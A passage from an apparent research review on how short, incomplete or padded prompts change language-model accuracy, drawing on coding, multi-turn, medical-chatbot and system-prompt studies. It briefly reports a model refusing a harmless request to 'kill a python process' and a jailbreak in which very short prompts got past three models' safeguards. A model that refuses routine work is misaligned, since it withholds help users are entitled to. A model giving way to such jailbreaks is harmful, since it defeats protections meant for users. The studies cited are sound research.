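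They first scored each model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the allowed answers, without having it write anything. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across the ten prompts in brackets. A "base" model has learned only to continue text, while an "instruct" model has been trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Test | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
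|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | MMLU (exam questions) | 43.6 (14.4) | 57.0 (0.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | SST2 (film reviews) | 69.2 (7.3) | 85.4 (4.3) |
| Llama 2 13B, base | AG News (news topics) | 60.5 (7.6) | 49.4 (3.8) |
| Llama 2 13B, instruct | AG News (news topics) | 61.6 (3.8) | 70.4 (1.3) |

A few bad prompts account for most of the MMLU result, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that vague prompts make a model fragile. Pecher and colleagues split the minimal prompts by how much probability the model gave to the answer letters A to D. Prompts above the average scored 52.7 percent, and prompts below it scored 22.4 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Only a split of seven to three produces the overall average of 43.6 percent. With the three bad prompts, the model gave each letter an average probability of about 0.02 percent, so the scoring compared four outputs the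 model was very unlikely to produce. Prompts with instructions scored about 4 points higher than the seven working prompts, compared with 13 points higher than all the minimal prompts.

On AG News, instructions lowered the scores of all three base models, but the result was very different when the team read what the models wrote. Llama 2's base version named the right topic 1.0 percent of the time with minimal prompts and 38.5 percent with instructions. With a minimal prompt, its reply usually didn't settle on any of the labels. Someone who uses the model's written replies would therefore prefer the instructions, even though they lowered accuracy by the other measure.

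Llama 2 scored 60.5 percent on AG News with the minimal prompts and 49.44 percent with the instruction prompts. Adding two worked examples for each of the four topics raised the minimal-prompt score to 76.8 percent but left the instruction-prompt score almost unchanged, at 49.41 percent. Eight new examples would normally have more effect than that, so perhaps they were never added to the instruction prompts.

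To find out which layers vague prompts affect, Pecher and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the model's internal activity at each layer. If a probe can pick out the right answer, the information is present at that layer. The probes usually did well in the middle layers with either kind of prompt, peaked around layer 20 and got much worse towards the end. They conclude that vague prompts mostly affect the final layers, where the model turns what it has worked out into words.

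This is more convincing for some tasks than others. A film review contains much evidence of its own sentiment, so a probe trained on labelled reviews could find it even if the model hadn't identified the task. MMLU is a harder test because the answer isn't in the question. Instructions clearly improved the probe's accuracy on MMLU in Llama 3.1's middle layers, which suggests that the vague prompts had also affected the model's reasoning.

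### When every attempt makes the same assumption

A vague prompt is less dangerous if the model's behaviour shows that the prompt is vague. A popular check is to ask the model the same question several times. If the answers reflect different readings of the prompt, the program can ask the user what they meant.

Richter and Papadakis (July 2026) tested this check on programming tasks in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. They used 378 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, along with versions rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, wrote ten programs for each. Two programs counted as the same reading of the problem if they gave the same output on every test input.

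All ten programs agreed on 50.3 to 73.0 percent of the flawed tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw. With 25 programs, the range was 23.8 to 61.6 percent, or 43.4 to 61.6 percent without one outlying result for Qwen. Vague prompts made the programs more varied on average, but for around half of the tasks the programs all agreed, so comparing them did not reveal the flaw.

Ten matching answers don't rule out a second reading of the prompt. If a second reading has probability q on each attempt, the chance of missing it ten times is (1 − q)¹⁰. This stays above 5 percent until q reaches about 0.26, so ten attempts can miss a reading that the model would choose a quarter of the time. A tester needs about 300 attempts to rule out readings with a probability above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost $391 for one pass through MBPP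 with Claude.

Agreement among the programs is harmful only when the shared reading is wrong. On 23 to 55 percent of the flawed tasks, all the programs followed the same reading and failed the benchmark's tests, compared with 10 to 11 percent of the original tasks. Some of the original tasks are also flawed. For example, one asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude always returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest integer.

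These "wrong" readings are not always the model's fault. A person given contradictory requirements would often choose the wrong one too, though the study did not measure how often. The figures are better evidence about the check than about the models' judgement, because a user who sees ten matching programs has no reason to suspect a problem.

Richter and Papadakis also simulated a helper that asks a question whenever GPT-4.1-mini's programs disagree. This raised the success rate on ambiguous tasks from 36.4 to 51.3 percent, still far below the 75.8 percent on the original tasks. The helper returned a wrong program without asking a question on 23 percent of the ambiguous tasks and 49.7 percent of the contradictory ones.

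A more direct approach would be to tell the model to look for gaps, as Golsefid did with some success. Richter and Papadakis didn't try this. It would also need to be tested on tasks with nothing missing, in case the model starts reporting gaps that aren't there.

### The same facts, one message at a time

People often start with a short request and fill in the details later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces to test how this affects accuracy. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the production rate, the target and the melting rate in later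 messages.

The team tested 15 models on six kinds of task and ran each conversation ten times. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instructions per message. On average, the models performed 39 percent worse than they did with the original instructions.

The drop could have happened because the pieces lost information or because the new wording was harder to follow. To check, the team also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list. Performance stayed at 95.1 percent of the original level, so splitting and rewording the prompt did little harm, and most of the drop came from receiving the pieces over several messages.

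The team tried two remedies on four of the tasks. One adds a final message that repeats every piece, and the other repeats all the earlier pieces in each new message.

| Average score | Original | All pieces in one list | One piece per message | Everything repeated at the end | Everything repeated each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

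The final reminder contains all the information in the one-message list, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with it. The main difference is the conversation that came before. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early and then rely on it. If that explains the lower score, a short first message causes errors that later information only partly corrects. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar effect when they put wrong totals in a model's history.

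The scoring makes the effect look smaller than it is, because models that received the pieces gradually could make several attempts, and a conversation counted as a success as soon as one was right.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that revealing the pieces in random order itself creates confusion, for example by changing a variable before defining it. Its experiments put the pieces in a logical order. The objection is partly valid for programming tasks, but the original order wasn't simply random. Laban and Hayashi always put the main request first and told the simulated user to choose whichever piece fitted best next.

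Most of the decline came from inconsistency. The models' best runs got 16 percent worse on average, while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. Splitting an instruction into only two pieces hurt the performance of both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and training may be able to fix the weakness. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) reports that training models to keep a running memory of the conversation recovered much of the loss.

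### Cutting a failing prompt down

When a long prompt fails, a tester can remove parts of it until only the cause is left. Programmers have automated this for decades. *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000) describes a procedure called delta debugging. Given a record of 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla web browser, the procedure cut it down to the three that caused the crash.

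Suppose a tester has added eight sentences to Lena's pencil problem and the model now gets it wrong. Unknown to the tester, the model fails only when added sentences 3 and 7 are both present. The tester removes only added sentences, so the correct answer stays 39. Delta debugging tests each half of the additions, then smaller portions. If no portion causes the failure alone, it tries removing one portion at a time.

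| Added sentences kept | Model's answer | What the procedure does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, then 5–8 | Right both times | Cuts the additions into quarters |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, then 7–8 | Right every time | Removes one quarter at a time |
| 3–8 | Wrong | Discards 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 7, 8 | Wrong | Discards 5 and 6 |
| 3, 4, 7, then 8 alone | Right every time | Removes one sentence at a time |
| 4, 7, 8 | Right | Keeps 3 |
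| 3, 7, 8 | Wrong | Discards 4 |
| 3, 8 | Right | Keeps 7 |
| 3, 7 | Wrong | Discards 8 and stops |

This takes 16 tests, because the procedure never repeats a test. Trying every combination would take 254. In the worst case, n pieces need n² + 3n tests, which is 88 for eight sentences. If a single sentence is the cause, about 2 log₂ n tests are enough, which is six for eight sentences.

The result is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any one remaining sentence makes the failure disappear. It may not be the only cause. Another pair among the discarded sentences could also make the model fail, and the procedure would not find it.

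Delta debugging assumes that the same input always gives the same result, which is a bad assumption for a language model. Suppose sentences 3 and 7 cause a wrong answer only 80 percent of the time. The example has four tests that should come out wrong, and the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. If one comes out right by luck, the procedure may keep a sentence it should have discarded. Running each test five times and taking the majority result raises the chance that all four come out wrong to about 79 percent, but takes 80 queries.

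In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) removed as much of a working prompt as possible while keeping the output the same. They repeated any test that seemed to succeed. Their prompt used a worked example of 1,749 characters to show models how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. Across six open models at two temperatures, they could remove an average of 65.3 percent of the example. The labels and formulas mostly stayed, while the ordinary prose was removed.

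This shows that much of the example was unnecessary for the two requests used to check the output. A third request might need some of the removed text, so it would be risky to conclude that two thirds of a typical prompt is unnecessary.

Other researchers use the method on more practical problems. *SkillReducer* (2026) shortens the descriptions that AI agents use to choose among their skills, while checking that the agent still chooses correctly. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the words that make a model refuse harmless requests. When a model refused to explain how to "kill a python process", a routine programming task, delta debugging traced the refusal to the word "kill". The model answered when "kill" was replaced with "terminate". The replacement is better evidence than the deletions because it changes one word and keeps the rest of the question intact.

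### What is left when the question is gone

Removing text can also show that a model did not need the question. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a method they call input reduction. They repeatedly deleted the word that mattered least to a model's answer, and stopped just before the answer changed. In one example, the model was asked what Tesla had spent Astor's money on, and it found the right answer in an accompanying paragraph. After the deletions, only the word "did" was left of the question. The model gave the same answer, and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91.

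People's score on such reading questions, however, fell from 80.6 to 31.7 when they saw only the reduced versions. In another example, the question was where the Broncos had practised for the Super Bowl. The procedure first removed the word "Broncos". Because the paragraph described two teams, the question no longer had a definite answer, but the model stayed as confident as before.

These were small, specialised models, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would respond to "did". But it shows that a model can answer correctly while relying on the paragraph alone, and a tester can see this more clearly by deleting the question than by adding any amount of text.

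Feng and colleagues also lessened the problem by training the models to be uncertain about shortened questions. Afterwards, the shortest version of a reading question that still got the same answer averaged about five words instead of about two. Accuracy on ordinary questions didn't drop.

*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) removed words from prompts in graded steps, whereas the usual stress test makes prompts more complex. These are the results on grade-school maths for two of the eight models tested.

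| Level | Words kept | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 89.8% | 90.8% |
| 1 | All but articles, prepositions and similar small words | 74.4% | 82.8% |
| 2 | Nouns, verbs and numbers | 22.1% | 41.5% |
| 3 | Nouns and numbers | 5.8% | 18.9% |
| 4 | The first 15 words of level 3 | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Much of this decline occurs because the shortened prompts no longer make the answer clear. At level 3, Lena's problem becomes "Lena 4 boxes pencils box 12 pencils Lena 9 pencils brother pencils Lena". Without "gives", the brother could just as well have given the 9 pencils to Lena, so 39 is no longer clearly right, yet a model that asked what the user meant would score zero.

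The limit on reply length also fell with each level, from 400 tokens to 20, and 20 tokens leave almost no room for working. Some of the starting scores are suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 36.2 percent of the complete problems right here, but 97.1 percent in another part of the study, where the system prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The level 1 results are the most useful, because those problems usually still make sense. They suggest that even small grammatical words help, at least for these models.

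Cutting words from a prompt does less damage when the least important ones are cut first. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) removed the least important 20 percent of each prompt in four language tasks, and most models did as well as before.

### Up, down, or up and then down

Adding text to a prompt should raise accuracy if the text supplies something the model would otherwise miss, such as a fact, a list of allowed answers or, as in Jo's ten-line prompt, a reason to think about the goal. It should lower accuracy if the prompt was already good enough and the new text competes with it. In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, the harmful text included the model's own earlier answers.

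A prompt can gain both relevant and irrelevant text as it grows, so accuracy can rise and then fall. The best evidence of this within a single model comes from Yu and colleagues' small test on competition mathematics, where a relevant hint helped the largest model and irrelevant hints then undid part of the gain. Jo's studies suggest the same pattern, but they switch models halfway through.

This doesn't mean that each task has an ideal prompt length. Suppose the odds of a correct answer start at 1 to 20, two useful sentences each multiply them by 10, and fifty lines of unrelated instructions each multiply them by 0.95. If the tester adds the useful sentences first, accuracy rises from 5 to 83 percent and then falls to 28. If the unrelated lines come first, it drops below 1 percent and then rises to 28. The final prompt has the same content in both cases, but the order of the additions determines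 the shape of the curve. This hypothetical example leaves out any effect of word order, but real curves also depend on the order of additions whenever a tester adds different kinds of text one after another.

A better design uses four versions of each question: the short original, one with the missing information added, one with irrelevant text of the same length added, and one with both. Each needs a partner question with the opposite answer, so that a model that habitually gives the same answer doesn't appear to understand. Li and colleagues ran the first three versions on CORE-100, without the partner questions. The fourth would show whether the missing information still helps when the model has to find it among irrelevant sentences.

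## Evidence from real users and deployed systems

An automated search can find a prompt that breaks a model, but it doesn't show whether anyone would send that prompt. In records of real conversations, most messages are very short. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a collection of conversations that also records what the users were thinking, the median user message is 13 tokens long, or about ten words. The car-wash question (18 words) and Lena's pencil problem (25 words) are both longer than that.

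### How little people type

Health questions to chatbots also tend to be short. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, selected 11,000 health conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs. Messages averaged 24 tokens, and the median was probably lower, because a few long messages can raise an average a lot. In 55 percent of the conversations the user wrote only one message, so the model never received any details that message left out.

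Conversations on other services are often a little longer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports a median of three exchanges for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and one for Perplexity, which many people use as a search engine. These figures come from conversations that users shared publicly, and people may be more likely to share long ones.

Companies often test their chatbots on simulated customers, which write far more than real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares 4,000 conversations between real customers and customer-service agents with 1,000 in which software played the customer.

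| Median per conversation | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Words from the customer | 19 | 111 |
| Messages from the customer | 3 | 6 |

This works out to roughly six words per message for real customers and 18 or 19 for simulated ones. The comparison covers only one simulator, so others may write shorter messages. But a company that relied on this one would rarely have tested its agent on messages as short as the ones its customers send.

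A short message can still be complete, as "What is a vasectomy?" is. But one person in Paruchuri and colleagues' data asked how to lower a lab value and only later mentioned that a doctor had called it genetic. The team doesn't estimate how often people leave out relevant details at first, and this would be hard to estimate from logs, which contain only what people eventually said. We therefore have good figures for the length of real prompts but not for their completeness.

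Logs are better evidence of how often people ask leading questions, such as whether a particular drug will work for their condition. These made up about 23 percent of messages asking about treatments. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of them and agreed that 18 were about an inappropriate treatment, which suggests that roughly 5 percent of treatment questions are leading questions about an inappropriate treatment. Paruchuri and colleagues didn't study how often the models endorsed these treatments, partly because some of the replies came from chatbots that are now years old.

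The user's message is also only part of the prompt. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products and found that their average length rose from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to more than 30,000 by the end of 2025. At that length, about 5,000 words, a ten-word question may make up only 0.2 percent of what the model receives. Wunderlich's car-wash test had no system prompt, so it does not represent commercial chatbots well. Jo's interview coach is closer to normal use.

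### The Oxford medical study

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when members of the public write the prompts. The Oxford-led team gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

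| | Models given the full scenario | People consulting the same models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 34.5% or less |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | 44.2% or less |

The people who consulted a model did no better than the control group.

Incomplete messages are one possible explanation for the 60-point gap in naming conditions. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, attribute the gap largely to incomplete or misrepresented information, and Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, give a similar explanation. In just over half of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the first message contained only part of the scenario.

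But the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 65 to 75 percent of conversations, so about 20 to 30 points of the gap arose before the model made its suggestions. The other 30 to 40 points arose afterwards, when the model had named a relevant condition but the participant didn't include it in their answer. The models often suggested several conditions, and participants may have had trouble telling which were right.

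So incomplete messages can explain at most about half of the gap, and probably less. Some people may never have asked what the condition was. Receiving the facts over several messages may also have hurt the models' performance, as it did in Laban and Hayashi's tests.

The gap for the course of action was much smaller, mainly because the models were often wrong even with the full scenario. Newer models still have this weakness. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 complete cases to 22 ChatGPT models. The best model chose the right level of care 74 percent of the time, and newer models were no more accurate overall than older ones.

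### When the model has all the facts

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Berlin in which participants read a real patient's description of symptoms and decided whether the case needed emergency care, a doctor or only self-care. The researchers had already given ChatGPT the whole description, so its reply was not based on an incomplete message. They showed that reply to about 300 of the participants, who then decided again. Accuracy was 54.8 percent before they saw the reply and 54.2 percent after.

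ChatGPT's replies changed some people's minds, mostly towards more urgent care. Participants' accuracy on emergencies rose from 68.2 to 90.9 percent, though there were too few emergencies for this to be statistically significant. On cases that needed only self-care, accuracy fell from 16.3 to 8.1 percent. A second group saw advice from Ada, a dedicated symptom checker, and their overall accuracy rose from 53.2 to 64.5 percent. People can evidently benefit from advice, so the problem was either what ChatGPT wrote or how people responded to it. The paper's figures don't show which, because its counts of who followed correct advice are inconsistent; for example, it gives 38 out of 52 as 57 percent.

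The way patients write seems to matter little, as long as the facts are there. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 60 exam-style medical cases as a patient might, without adding or removing any facts. A doctor checked the rewrites and had eight replaced. Six models then decided how urgently each patient needed care.

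| Average accuracy | Exam-style wording | Patient-style wording |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is a letter from A to D | 81.8% | 84.4% |
| Answer is in the model's own words | 80.6% | 78.7% |

Patient-style wording raised accuracy by about 3 points on multiple-choice questions and lowered it by about 2 points when the models answered freely. Both changes are much smaller than the Oxford gap. The rewrites are still tidier than real messages, because each contains every fact in the original case.

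The study also shows how a test can exaggerate the danger. For the four clearest emergencies, half of the models' free-text replies to the patient-style messages were scored as not urgent enough. Those replies all told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which counted as "within 24 to 48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". That may be too slow for someone with severe asthma, but it is a much smaller error than telling them to stay at home. Many replies told the patient to go to hospital if a particular symptom was present, which is sensible in a conversation but can't get full credit when the test ends after one reply.

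### What happens when the model asks first

Missing facts matter when people describe their own symptoms. The best evidence for this comes from the SymptomAI study, in which Breda and colleagues put a Gemini-based chatbot in the Fitbit app and 13,917 people completed a conversation with it. The app randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four asked for more information, some with a doctor's standard questions and others with questions the model chose.

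The four interviewing versions were on average 27.57 percent more accurate than the user-led version. They included the right diagnosis among their five suggestions in roughly 72 to 78 percent of cases. It is unclear from the paper whether 27.57 percent is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The improvement is large either way, since the user-led version would have scored about 59 percent if the increase is relative and about 47 percent if it is in percentage points.

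Users were randomly assigned to a version, so the difference can't come from talkative people choosing the chatbot that asks more questions. But the interviewing versions also made the model work through the case in a more orderly way, which could have helped even without new facts. The team could separate this effect from that of the extra facts by giving the user-led version all the facts from a finished interview in one message.

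The study may also underestimate how much very short messages reduce accuracy. The team measured accuracy only for the 1,228 of the 13,917 people who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. They also dropped conversations in which the user wrote fewer than ten words in total, or in which an automatic check found too little information for a diagnosis. A few questions would probably have helped most in those conversations.

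People don't seem to mind when a chatbot asks them questions. Sayres and colleagues had 130 people discuss their own health concerns with two chatbots, one of which asked for context. Participants rated that one more helpful and more relevant to their situation, though the study didn't measure whether its answers were more accurate. In earlier interviews, the team found that people may leave out a detail because they don't know it matters, so telling users to write longer prompts would only partly solve the problem.

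Models rarely ask for missing information on their own. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), AI research agents usually answered incomplete requests without recognising that anything was missing. The models Golsefid tested did much better, but their prompt had warned them to look for gaps. The results for agents given no such warning are probably a better guide to everyday use.

A company that tracks only its agents' completion rate might not notice the resulting failures. *AM-Bench* (2026) reports that agents finished slightly more tasks when requests left out a constraint, such as something the agent must avoid, than when the instructions were complete. Every task they finished from the incomplete requests failed the check for the missing constraint.

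### The audit of system prompts

Lin and colleagues' audit, published in July 2026, covers what developers tell their models. The team labelled instructions in each system prompt as protective of users or problematic for them. Telling the model never to make things up is protective, while telling it to deny being an AI is problematic. Nearly every product had at least one protective instruction, and 34 of the 88 had at least one problematic one. The team then calculated a balance for each product:

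balance = (protective − problematic) / (protective + problematic) × 100%

Most products scored close to 100 percent. The lowest scores, down to −20 percent, all came from products with system prompts under 4 KB (about 650 words). That is short for a system prompt but far longer than most prompts in the experiments on short questions.

Lin and colleagues describe short prompts as "disproportionately vulnerable", but part of this pattern comes from the scoring formula. A product with one problematic instruction scores 97 percent if it also has 60 protective instructions, but 33 percent if it has only two. Lin and colleagues themselves attribute the low scores to a lack of protective text.

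More importantly, this is a correlation between a prompt's length and its contents, and the team didn't run the products to see how they behave. A model's training gives it some safeguards that don't depend on the system prompt, so a product with a short one may still treat its users well. Models also often drop some rules when they have many to follow, so a long list of protections doesn't guarantee good treatment. To find out whether the missing instructions matter, researchers could give the same model each system prompt, send it the same requests, and then repeat the test with the protective instructions added to the short prompts.

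The audit's sample may also over-represent products whose system prompts are easy to extract, because it came from public repositories of leaked or disclosed prompts. The prompt lengths are uncertain too. The audit's copy of Claude Opus 4.6's prompt had 102,000 characters, while a version in another repository had 237,000 because it included full descriptions of the model's tools. Some of the shortest prompts could be incomplete copies.

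Short user messages can also be a problem for safeguards. In 2025, 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Super Short Prompt"* reported that an extremely brief request gave the safeguards of three then-current models too little context to judge intent.

### Getting from a pattern to a cause

In the audit, longer system prompts contained more protections, yet in many experiments extra text made models less accurate. Both can be true because the audit counts what is in the prompt, while the experiments measure what the model does with it. A developer who adds 20 protective instructions could make a product safer in conversations about self-harm but worse at answering simple questions. Neither the audit nor most of the experiments would detect that trade-off, because each covers only one side of it.

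The evidence on missing information is more consistent. Restoring a missing fact helped in CORE-100 and in Richter and Papadakis's programming tasks, and asking for more information helped Fitbit users with real symptoms. The Oxford and Berlin studies add another cause of failure, which is that people may not make good use of the answer. A stress test that scores only the model's reply would miss this and count many of the Oxford conversations as successes.

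Conversation logs alone would not have shown why any of this happens. People who write short messages may differ from people who write long ones in what they ask, how much they already know and which product they use, and any of these differences could be responsible if short messages got worse answers. Even when one product clearly fails, the developer has to change the prompt and run it again to find the cause. Companies can run a similar test with real users by giving a random half of them a chatbot that asks a question before it answers, then comparing the two halves. They would need to keep the shortest conversations in the data and check what people did with the advice.
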